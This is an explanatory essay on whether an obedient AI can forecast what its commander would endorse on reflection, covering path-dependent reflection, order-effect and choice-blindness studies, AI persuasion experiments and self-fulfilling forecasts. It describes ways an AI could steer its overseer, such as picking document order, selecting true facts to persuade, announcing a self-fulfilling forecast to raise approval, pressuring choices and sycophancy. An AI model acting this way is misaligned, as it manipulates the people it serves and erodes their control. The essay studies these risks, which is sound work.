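# Self-fulfilling AI forecasts of what a commander would endorse on reflection

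## What does it mean to forecast a commander's reflective verdict?

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true at least partly because somebody made it. In a bank run, the usual example, depositors hear that the bank will fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Self-fulfilling forecasts also arise in AI safety. Suppose engineers want an AI that keeps obeying a person even after it becomes far more capable than that person. Some of the person's orders will be vague, and some will be based on mistakes. One natural proposal is for the AI to do what the person would want after learning more and thinking it over. The AI has to predict what that would be, and it may also control what the person learns.

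The commander is the person whose orders the AI must obey, and her reflective verdict is what she would endorse after learning more and thinking carefully. Suppose she orders the AI to secure a town's water supply. One way to do this would flood a valley where people live, and her order does not mention the valley. Should the AI flood it?

### Why an obedient AI would forecast at all

AI developers already aim for something close to obedience. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* calls instruction-following the de facto main target of alignment work and says it will probably remain so until the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). But following an instruction takes interpretation. OpenAI expects autonomous models to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while keeping side effects under control, according to *Inside our approach to the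 Model Spec* (2026), a post about its rules for model behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Anthropic wants its Claude models to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to respect standards that a user would not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

Better instructions would shrink the problem, but people struggle to write down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment on choices under risk. One AI agent received a subject's past choices, and another received the same subject's written instructions. The first predicted 74% of new choices correctly and the second 71%, though about a quarter of the subjects conveyed their preferences better in writing. Both agents got over a quarter of the choices wrong, which is more worrying for a commander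 than the small gap between them. Some of those errors probably come from subjects who choose inconsistently.

Other orders are clear but still defeat their own purpose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what a powerful AI should aim for, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A complies with his request but gives him nothing he wants. A commander who wrongly believes the valley is empty is in the same position. Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will later wish he had chosen box B, he really wanted "the box containing the diamond," and he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

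Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI quickly becomes impractical if it has to ask a human, such as the commander, about every medium- or long-term decision. He makes this argument in the discussion below *Task-directed AGI*, a page about order-following AI on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment. The burden grows because the human will also want advice from other AI systems, which need human decisions of their own. Frequent questions also wear people out. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many of them click through by reflex.

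Christiano's alternative is an AI that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what she would have answered. He claims that if an AI that always asks is safe, the AI that predicts will fail catastrophically only when it predicts badly. He also thinks the catastrophic errors are the easy ones to avoid, since the AI doesn't need a subtle model of a person to predict that she won't order her own death.

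Yudkowsky grants much of this but doubts that the predictions would be accurate. A person who has actually answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from someone whose first 99 answers were only simulated. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a human would raise some vital objection in about one round out of a hundred. The best guess for any single round is that she stays silent, so an AI that makes the best guess in all hundred rounds never predicts the objection.

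Much of this dispute is about accuracy, but a forecast can be accurate only if there is a correct answer. It is fairly safe to assume there is one when the AI forecasts what the commander would say right now. That assumption gets weaker the further the forecast goes beyond her present opinions.

### The levels of "Do What I Mean"

Yudkowsky's "Do What I Mean" hierarchy sorts AIs by how much they model the user. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* illustrates it with an order to cure cancer, where the crudest AI may remove the cancer and kill the patient. The six levels carry over to the valley:

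1. No understanding of human intentions. The AI may propose the flood because nothing in its model separates an inhabited valley from an empty one. The commander has to spot the problem and veto the plan.
2. Do What You Don't Know I Dislike. The AI has a general idea of what people care about, including their homes and their health. Fewer of its plans need a veto.
3. Do What You Know I Understood. The AI also models the commander's beliefs. If she expects the flood to cover empty land and the AI expects it to cover houses, the AI reports the difference.
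4. Do What I Know I Mean. The AI has a predictive model of her psychology. It can infer that she wants the water because she cares about the townspeople, and it can guess how she would answer a question today.
5. Do What I Don't Know I Mean. The AI extrapolates a little. It notices when she is about to do something that a further piece of knowledge might make her reconsider.
6. Extrapolated volition. The AI does what it thinks she would have told it to do if she were as smart as the AI, with better knowledge and a better ability to weigh arguments.

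The AI starts to predict changes of mind at level five. Below that, the commander can test a forecast about herself by answering the question. From level five up, the AI forecasts what she would think if she knew things she doesn't yet know, so she can't check the forecast against her current opinions. This is presumably why Arbital recommends that an AI at this level warn the user instead of acting for her, unless its model has proved highly reliable.

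Each step up adds risks. A user whose AI guesses right 99% of the time may stop checking its guesses, even if she needs it to be right 99.999999% of the time. A detailed model of her psychology also makes it easier for the AI to deceive her if something else in the system goes wrong. The strangest hazard is the consultation itself. The page imagines an AI telling its user that a superhuman version of her would want her to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, because it might change her mind about some things. The spiral probably would change her mind, but a good argument might too, and an AI that predicts only whether she will change her mind has no grounds for preferring the argument.

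Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is about extrapolated volition, the top level. He wrote it with all of humanity in mind and defined the target as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. For a single commander, the basic idea is to start with the person as she is, improve her knowledge and reasoning step by step, and determine what she then wants. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic." He warns that calling its output a person's volition doesn't make it so, since somebody could replace the person in the model with a potted plant, decode its waving leaves, and give the result the same name.

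He also gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Spread is unpredictability. He thinks friends should not extrapolate each other's wishes past the point where the other person would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that.

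### Verdicts depend on paths

In the diamond case, Fred's choice depends only on which box holds the diamond. He wants box B whether he learns this from a note or by opening the lid. Yudkowsky then asks Fred the harder question of what a friendly AI's code should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer in the story and would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

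Those years of education are a reflective path, meaning the sequence of information, arguments, conversations and experiences through which a person reflects. Path-dependence means that different reflective paths lead the same person to different verdicts.

The valley example can show this with some numbers, which are invented, like the story. The commander will read two accurate dossiers to the end, one written by the town's engineers and the other by the valley's residents. She approves the flood with probability 0.8 if she reads the engineers' dossier first, and 0.1 if she reads the residents' first. If a fair coin settles the order, she approves with probability 0.45, which is the baseline, or the probability of approval when the AI announces no forecast and does not choose the reading order. Real people's judgments do sometimes shift with the order of what they read, though the gap here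 is deliberately large.

The commander has learned more and thought carefully whichever dossier she reads first, so both results meet the definition of her reflective verdict on the flood. Yudkowsky would call this spread. He lists quantum randomness, unknown facts and intractable computations as sources of spread, and nobody in the story can control those, but the AI that hands her the two dossiers can choose their order.

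Steering means choosing a reflective path because of the verdict it leads to. An AI that puts the engineers' dossier on top because it arrived first is not steering, even though this changes the probability of approval exactly as much as if the AI had done it to get the flood approved. An observer who sees only the stack of paper can't tell which reason the AI had.

A manufactured verdict is one that the commander reaches because the AI chose the path that leads to it. The term also covers a verdict that the AI attributes to her after only imagining her reading, if the AI chose the path in the same way. Steering produces manufactured verdicts, but an AI can also produce one by accident if it sorts documents out of habit and the sorting happens to determine the verdict.

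Could the commander settle the question herself by looking back and judging whether she reflected well? *Constructive Alignment* (2026) contains a formal version of this test. Let τ be the whole trajectory a person goes through and θ_T her preferences at its end, time T. The score is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

where D_refl is high if she would, by the lights of θ_T, prefer some readily available revision of the trajectory, and low if she stably endorses it. This improves on asking her in the middle, when a passing mood may speak for her. It does not rescue the idea of a single verdict, because the trajectory shapes the preferences that then grade it. The commander who read the engineers first may look back with satisfaction, and so may the commander who read the residents first. The test has more force if she also learns how the AI picked the order, since she might then wish for a different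 one.

### Three ways to use the forecast

An AI can use the commander's reflective verdict in three ways to settle the valley question, and each way carries a different danger.

In the announced case, the AI tells the commander that she would probably approve the flood on reflection, and then she gives her verdict. That verdict can be used to test the forecast, but the forecast may have influenced it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) offers thin evidence of such influence, from a few remarks in a design exercise. Participants helped build AI agents to represent their preferences, then compared the agents' answers with their own on the same scenarios. Where the two differed, participants mostly had something to correct, but occasionally a participant preferred the agent's answer, and some even changed their own view to match it. The agents' answers were always decisive, unlike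 some of the participants' own. Some participants who preferred the agent's answer may simply have recognized a better statement of what they already thought.

In the silent case, the AI acts on a forecast without telling the commander. It floods the valley if it computes that she would approve, and otherwise looks for water elsewhere. She may never open either dossier. Christiano's predicting AI works this way in every round where it does not call the human. The reflection happens only inside the AI's computation, and if the commander never reflects for herself, there is no verdict of her own that could show the forecast was wrong. The AI still has to compute her verdict with one dossier placed before the other, or average over both orders.

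In the guided case, the AI leads the commander through a real reflection and reports the result. It gives her the dossiers, answers her questions, perhaps suggests when she has read enough, and then records her decision. Researchers already build modest versions of this. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides users through a reflective dialogue and the resulting preferences are used to align an AI. The paper's premise is that people rarely start with finished preferences and instead form them during reflection. If that is right, a guide can help the commander form her preferences, but it can also distort them, since whoever runs the dialogue influences the preferences it is supposed to discover.

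A guide can bias a person's reflection without anyone intending it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on a randomized trial that compared an AI reflection agent with journaling. The agent's script required it to get a decision at each step, and it did. Nearly half of its requests to decide came with praise for one of the options. One request in seven repeated an earlier one after the participant had declined to choose, and those repeats produced the weakest commitments in the trial. The participants who got the most requests ended up with the most doubt about their plans, but this is a correlation, and hesitant people may draw more requests.

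This agent was probably not steering, as defined above, because its script required a decision but not a particular one. The praise still went to only one option, and a log of the participants' choices would record the results as their own considered views.

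## Does one person's reflection lead to one verdict or to several?

In the valley story, the commander's verdict on the flood depends heavily on which of two dossiers she reads first. That order might stop mattering if she also learned every other relevant fact, lived in the valley for a while, and argued with both sides for ten years. An AI could then forecast her final verdict without considering the path her reflection took.

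Philosophers debating what is good for a person have disagreed about whether one person's reflection leads to a single verdict. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the question on a smaller scale, in people who had only minutes or days to think.

### What full information leaves open

A full-information account defines a person's good, roughly, as whatever she would choose for her own life if she fully understood her circumstances and options. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the appeal of this view. In one of his examples, a thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass after learning that it is poison. In another, someone wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. In both cases the new fact seems to improve the person's desires.

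crazy88, who wrote about these accounts on the forum LessWrong with a co-author, traces them back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and compares them with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The two projects differ in purpose. Most of the philosophers want to define what is good for a person, so their accounts have to give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation only has to help an AI find out what the person values, to a reasonable level of accuracy. An obedient AI needs even less, because it only has to know whether the commander would approve. Some objections to full-information accounts therefore don't touch it, but the objection that one person has several informed selves does.

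Some choices change the person who makes them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as a secular or a religious life, or a career in the arts or in business. Each option would give the chooser different loves and hates, so she has to compare the pleasures and pains of the different people she would become. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which a person can compare because eating licorice doesn't change her tastes. Someone deciding whether to become more attentive to other people's feelings or to settle into "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it had no personality left with which to prefer either.

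Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown a fully informed adviser to be impossible. He also points out that her target is complete information. She might accept the account if "full information" meant only everything the person is capable of knowing. That would rescue a theory of what is good for people, but it doesn't help the commander much. If the commander can take in only part of what there is to know, somebody has to decide which part, and an AI that runs her reflection is well placed to make that choice.

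Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections, which crazy88 calls "too many voices," is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of informed selves who may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one self's preferences against another's. The claim that they would all agree needs its own argument.

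Sobel also claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can distort her experience of the next. The commander might have to spend a year farming in the valley and then a year queueing for water in the town to understand what the flood means to each group. But her year as a farmer could change how she experienced the queue. Sobel considers a procedure that would erase her memory of the first year before the second began and restore it at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a year of farming may be very different from living it, and that the returning memories might leave her unable to judge either year well, or even drive her insane.

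Two versions of the same person could read the same books and have the same experiences, forget none of them, and still end up with different values because the order was different. A thought experiment from recent philosophy shows how hard it is to say which of them went wrong. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which regularly turns its readers into egoists, would do the same to her, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She will say that it opened her eyes if she reads it, and that she escaped a kind of brainwashing if she avoids it. An AI could forecast both reactions perfectly and still not know whether her reflection should include reading the novel.

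Facts correct mistakes about means much more easily than they settle ends. The commander can learn exactly how many houses stand in the valley and how many people in the town lack water, but she still has to decide how to weigh a family's home against a neighbor's need for water. If she had a list of goals with exact weights, the AI could add knowledge and check that the list stayed the same. People instead have habits, intuitions and half-formed principles that conflict, and reflection is partly deciding which of these to give up.

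Let V(c, π) be the verdict that a commander c, as she is today, would reach by following a reflective path π. Once someone specifies π, the AI has a well-defined thing to forecast, even if the answer is only a probability. The claim "she would approve on reflection" doesn't specify π. This omission is harmless if she would reach the same verdict on every path where she learns more and thinks carefully. If her verdict would differ between those paths, the claim has no single truth value, however skilled the AI is at forecasting.

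### What convergence would require

One reply is that a person who reflects for long enough will reach the same verdict however the reflection happened to begin. Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolated volition relies on something like this, since it covers wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", as quoted by crazy88. This limits the procedure to questions on which different paths of reflection agree, and there may be few of them.

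Other philosophers have tried to show that agreement is likely. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* surveys the published answers to Sobel and Rosati. Stephen Campbell hopes that idealized judges will ultimately converge even though each comparison they make is rough, much as people can compare flavors of ice cream without perfect precision. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can know what a life is like without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. If he is right, the commander could learn about farming without coming to side with the farmers, and the order of her lessons would influence her less.

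Gwern responds by dropping the demand for a judge who never errs, which no judge could meet because some questions about complex systems can't be settled by any computation. This is a fair reply to the charge that idealized judges make mistakes. It is less useful against path-dependence, because a verdict can be mistaken only if there is a correct one. Gwern quotes a related argument by the philosopher David Enoch. People have a reason to keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. They would have no such reason if the watch's reading determined the time. Similarly, averaging many imperfect reflections makes sense if they scatter around an answer that exists independently of them, but if the reflections create the answer, the average is only another candidate.

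When the commander's doubts are purely factual, mathematics supports convergence on one verdict. Suppose her only question is whether the flood would save more lives than it takes, and she starts at even odds. The engineers' evidence multiplies the odds in favor by 4, and the residents' evidence divides them by 6. She ends up with odds of 4 to 6, or a probability of 0.4, whichever she reads first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Order does matter for real readers when the first dossier affects how they interpret the second. She might treat the residents' letters as special pleading if she read them after the engineers' dossier, but as testimony if she read them first.

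A person can stop changing her mind without having found the answer. Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows why. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same color, and repeats. The share of red balls jumps around at first, then moves less and less as it approaches a limit. That limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws influence it most. Someone who watched a single urn settle might wrongly suppose that its limit was fixed from the start.

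A commander who seeks out more of whatever has persuaded her so far resembles the urn. Her opinions would settle, but they would settle somewhere else if she had started with the other dossier. If the color of each new ball instead came from an outside source with fixed proportions, say 40% red, the share of red would approach 40% whatever the first draws were. For reflection to converge in this way, the commander must keep meeting material that doesn't depend on her current leanings, and she must keep responding to it in much the same way. An AI that chose her reading to match her interests, as recommendation systems do, would make her reflection more like the first urn.

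The egoist novel breaks the second condition because it changes how its reader responds to everything that comes later. A convinced egoist can read every reply to egoism and find them all irrelevant. Reflection can also stop early, because some people would lock in their present beliefs if they could and avoid anything that might disturb them. Their verdict would then be stable but uninformed.

Even if all paths converged, the endpoint could be bad. Some idea might capture everybody who meets it, whatever they read beforehand, as Arbital's glowing spiral captures whoever stares at it. Convergence would mean that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of path, but it wouldn't show that the commander, as she is now, should trust that result.

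A more modest and plausible reply is that different paths of reflection need to agree only on most questions. It is hard to imagine the commander reflecting carefully and then wanting the AI to poison the water supply she asked it to secure. Christiano's claim that an AI can easily avoid catastrophic errors requires only this much agreement. But orders tend to be unclear where considerations compete, and the commander is likely to weigh those considerations differently on different paths. An AI would therefore probably need forecasts most on the questions where the paths agree least. No study has measured how often that happens.

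crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated along different developmental paths, and letting them vote and trade. This accepts that there are several verdicts and offers a way to combine them. The result then depends on who gets a seat. They note that if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a randomly chosen parliament might produce "a vote by the mad."

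### Order effects and false memories of one's own opinion

Nobody has observed a person finish a long reflection, so experiments can't directly show whether V(c, π) varies at the limit. They can still show whether the path affects considered judgments, how large the effect is, and whether expertise or extra thought removes it.

Professional philosophers are a good group to test because they reason about moral cases for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in varying order to 324 philosophers and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. Two of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can save five people by pushing a man into the path of a runaway vehicle, and in the other, by diverting the vehicle toward him. Participants who saw the pushing case first tended to judge the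 diversion more harshly. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is more troubling because a person can apply a principle to every later question.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the philosophers had answered too fast. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question were as susceptible as the rest, and so were those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

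These results support path-dependence in careful, well-informed people, but over a very short path. The participants answered a survey about imaginary cases and had no reason to revisit their answers. A philosopher who learned that the order had swayed her might correct for it, and a commander could do the same if the AI told her how it had arranged her reading.

Research on choice blindness shows that a path can also shape a verdict through a person's beliefs about her own earlier answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. After participants had rated the statements, a hidden mechanism in the survey reversed the meaning of two of them, so participants seemed to have taken the opposite positions. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at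 least one reversal, and many argued coherently for a view they had rejected minutes earlier.

The same group found similar results for politics. Hall and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign, and the voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that participants' attitudes shifted toward the false answers and that the shift was still present a week later. It was larger when participants had given reasons for the answer they supposedly chose.

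These experiments all depended on deceiving people, whereas the dossiers in the valley story are accurate. But an AI that guides a reflection over months will probably keep the record of the commander's conclusions. If it misreports one, even by accident, she may accept the false version as her own and argue for it. The experiments with lasting effects suggest that asking her to explain her view, even as a safeguard, could make the error last.

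### How far balanced deliberation moves people

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closer to what most people would call good reflection. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them vetted, balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts, and take the survey again.

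*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) collected the results of four such polls from 2019 to 2023, with a total of 2,460 American participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behavior of chatbots. On scales from 0 to 10, deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points and reduced the standard deviation of opinion overall by 0.13. These average changes are small, although Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research by Fishkin in which substantial shifts in average opinion were not uncommon.

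They then used the polls as a standard for judging AI influence. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Three quarters of them discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those participants said the chat had changed their views. A participant's answers before and after the chat differed by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. Some of that difference is the normal variation in answering the same question twice.

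The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to be responsible. This is some of the better evidence for the convergence reply, since two different processes moved average opinion in similar directions. The two processes differed on polarization. After the AI conversations, the gap between the parties stayed about the same, with a change of +0.03, and the spread of opinion grew slightly, although not clearly more than in the control group. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, suspect that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, might explain the difference.

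Averages can also hide a lot of path-dependence. If half of the participants moved up two points after one process and the other half moved down two, the average would not change. A second process could move each half the opposite way and produce the same average. The comparison also involves different people, so it can't show whether any one person would have reached the same opinion through both processes.

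Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark makes a related assumption, that a different random sample of the public wouldn't have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. This treats deliberation as roughly path-independent for groups. A direct test for individuals would randomly assign people to several equally balanced sets of materials and discussion partners, then check whether similar people came to hold different views.

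### How hard an AI can push, and for how long

Unlike the AIs in that experiment, those studied by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were instructed to persuade. In this report's terms, they were steering, because they chose their arguments according to the opinion those arguments would produce. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

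The AIs moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group. Ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, even though they had helped pick the issues, done about eight hours of paid research, and stood to win cash prizes. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, they reached 9.7. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

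Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's persuasive advantage to the quantity of information it gave, rather than to the flattery or emotional pressure a commander might expect. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

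This is awkward for any definition of a reflective verdict that begins with learning more. A commander who asks her AI for the relevant facts is asking for what moved people most in these experiments. Insisting on accuracy won't easily protect her, because the AI can pick from thousands of true facts the ones that favor the flood. The AI's advantage was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue, and a commander will know less than her AI about most things.

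The study is limited evidence of path-dependence. It compared persuasion for a proposal with a neutral chat, not with equally skilled persuasion against it, so it doesn't show how much one person's verdict could depend on which side the AI argued. Fifteen minutes with an advocate is also a poor proxy for careful thought. For a commander, hearing both sides at length might cancel out much of the effect.

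These effects mostly faded with time. In September 2026, the researchers ran a follow-up that they had not preregistered, in which 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence relative to the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

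This decay gives some support to convergence, since a single push seems to have only a small lasting effect. But as far as anyone knows, the participants were not reflecting in the meantime, so their return to roughly where they started is weak evidence of where sustained thought would have taken them. Decay also helps the commander only if the AI waits for it. If she approves the flood on the afternoon of the conversation and the AI opens the gates that evening, the valley will be under water long before her opinion drifts back.

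Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it. An AI that has served the commander for years would have had thousands of conversations with her, and by then she might have no earlier opinion to return to.

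## How can telling the commander the forecast make it come true?

Announcing a forecast takes a few seconds, while the AIs in the persuasion experiments had about 15 minutes to change somebody's mind. Suppose the AI tells the commander, before she opens either dossier, that she has an 80% chance of approving the flood. She may treat this as advice, since the AI knows her well and has read both dossiers. Or she may resent it and give the residents' letters extra attention. A coin still decides which dossier she reads first, but her chance of approving the flood may no longer be the baseline of 0.45.

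To announce a correct forecast, the AI must predict what the commander will do after hearing it. Economists encountered this problem in the 1920s, and one concluded that it had no solution.

### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarize his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Morgenstern thought this separated social forecasts from forecasts of natural events. An eclipse, for instance, happens on schedule whatever astronomers publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add the modern example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. In another of their examples, a traffic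 service announces that a road is clear, and drivers take it until it no longer is.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon, in the same year, studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to join the winning side or rally to the losing one. All three concluded that a public prediction can change events and still come true.

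Their argument also applies to the commander. Let her reaction function, g(p), be the true probability that she approves the flood after the AI announces the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if g(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after she hears it. If forecasts don't affect her, g(p) is 0.45 for every p, so 0.45 is the only fixed point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a pencil. The announced forecast runs along the bottom of a square, the resulting probability runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve for g runs from the left edge to the right edge, and nobody can draw it without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. In symbols, g(p) − p can't be negative when p = 0 or positive when p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere if g is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast changes the probability of approval only a tiny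 amount.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the reaction function, including how far people believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different function, so the right forecast for a trusting commander may be wrong for a skeptical one. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

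Continuity is also an assumption about how people react. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but mentions one critic, Henshel, who thought that real social reactions violate continuity and that the result therefore rarely applies. The commander would probably react to 61% and 62% in the same way. But 49% and 51% may sound to her like a no and a yes, and her reaction could jump between them.

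### A commander who defies the forecast

Suppose the commander is determined to prove the AI wrong. She approves the flood if the forecast is 50% or lower and refuses if it is higher. Her reaction function is discontinuous, dropping from 1 to 0 just above p = 0.5, and no forecast is a fixed point. If she were a milder contrarian whose probability of approving fell evenly as the forecast rose, so that g(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

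Philosophers discussed the stubborn version while arguing about free will. In Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a textbook supplement, a man reads a scientist's "book of life" about himself and puts on whichever socks the book says he won't wear. If the scientist anticipates this and changes the entry, the man changes his socks again. Alvin Goldman's paper "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life" is about such examples. The man can defy the book only because he reads it first, so he is still predictable in some contexts.

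Donald MacKay argued around 1960 that even a perfect brain scientist couldn't forecast a person's choice in a way that she would be bound to accept. Hearing the forecast changes the brain that the scientist measured. The scientist could allow for that change and find a forecast that will be correct if the person believes it. But she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because it was only meant to be correct if she believed it. The commander's fixed points have the same limitation, since g already assumes a certain amount of trust in the AI.

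Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a chooser contrapredictive if she values surprising the predictor more than getting her best option instead of her worst. To meet this demanding condition, the commander would have to care more about proving the AI wrong than about whether the valley floods. Scriven claims that even a secret prediction can fail against such a person, because she can work out the prediction herself and defy it if she has the predictor's data and enough computing power.

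Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven has assumed that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one computes, the more the other may need to. Lewis and Richardson agree that a chooser can defy a prediction she has heard, because then she doesn't need to calculate anything. So a commander who is far less capable than her AI can still defy any forecast it tells her, even though she has little hope of duplicating its calculations.

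The commander doesn't need free will to falsify a forecast she has been told. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that it would be easy to build a device that falsifies any prediction revealed to it. A lamp would do this if it switched on when someone typed in the forecast "off" and switched off when someone typed "on".

Scriven argues that a predictor can't avoid the problem by forecasting probabilities instead of choices. If it expects the commander to pick from some set of options r% of the time, she can pick from it (100 − r)% of the time. This fails when r = 50, because the two percentages are then equal, which is the same fixed point the milder contrarian had. To defeat every forecast, she must also break the pattern at 50%, and by the 1954 argument her reaction function must then jump somewhere.

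An AI could still look accurate with a commander like this. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn randomized forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even when the reaction function jumps or moves against the forecast. Suppose the AI flips a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. The defiant commander approves after hearing 49% and refuses after hearing 51%. Over many decisions, the average forecast is 50% and she approves half the time, so an auditor who groups all forecasts near 50% finds no error, even though each forecast is badly wrong. The algorithm also needs to observe many decisions, but the commander decides about this valley only once.

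### Three accurate forecasts for the valley

Most people probably don't go to such lengths. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe two ways that voters may react to polls. Some shift toward the leading party, which is the bandwagon effect, and some toward a trailing party, which is the underdog effect. Suppose the commander reacts in the bandwagon direction, so a higher forecast makes her more likely to approve the flood. Her reaction function is

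g(p) = p − (p − 0.2)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.8).

This function is invented, but it has the same form as the one that *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run.

The product on the right is zero when p is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so these are the fixed points. If the AI announces 20%, the commander approves with probability 0.2, and if it announces 80%, she approves with probability 0.8. Both forecasts are exactly right, so the AI can make approval four times as likely without saying anything false.

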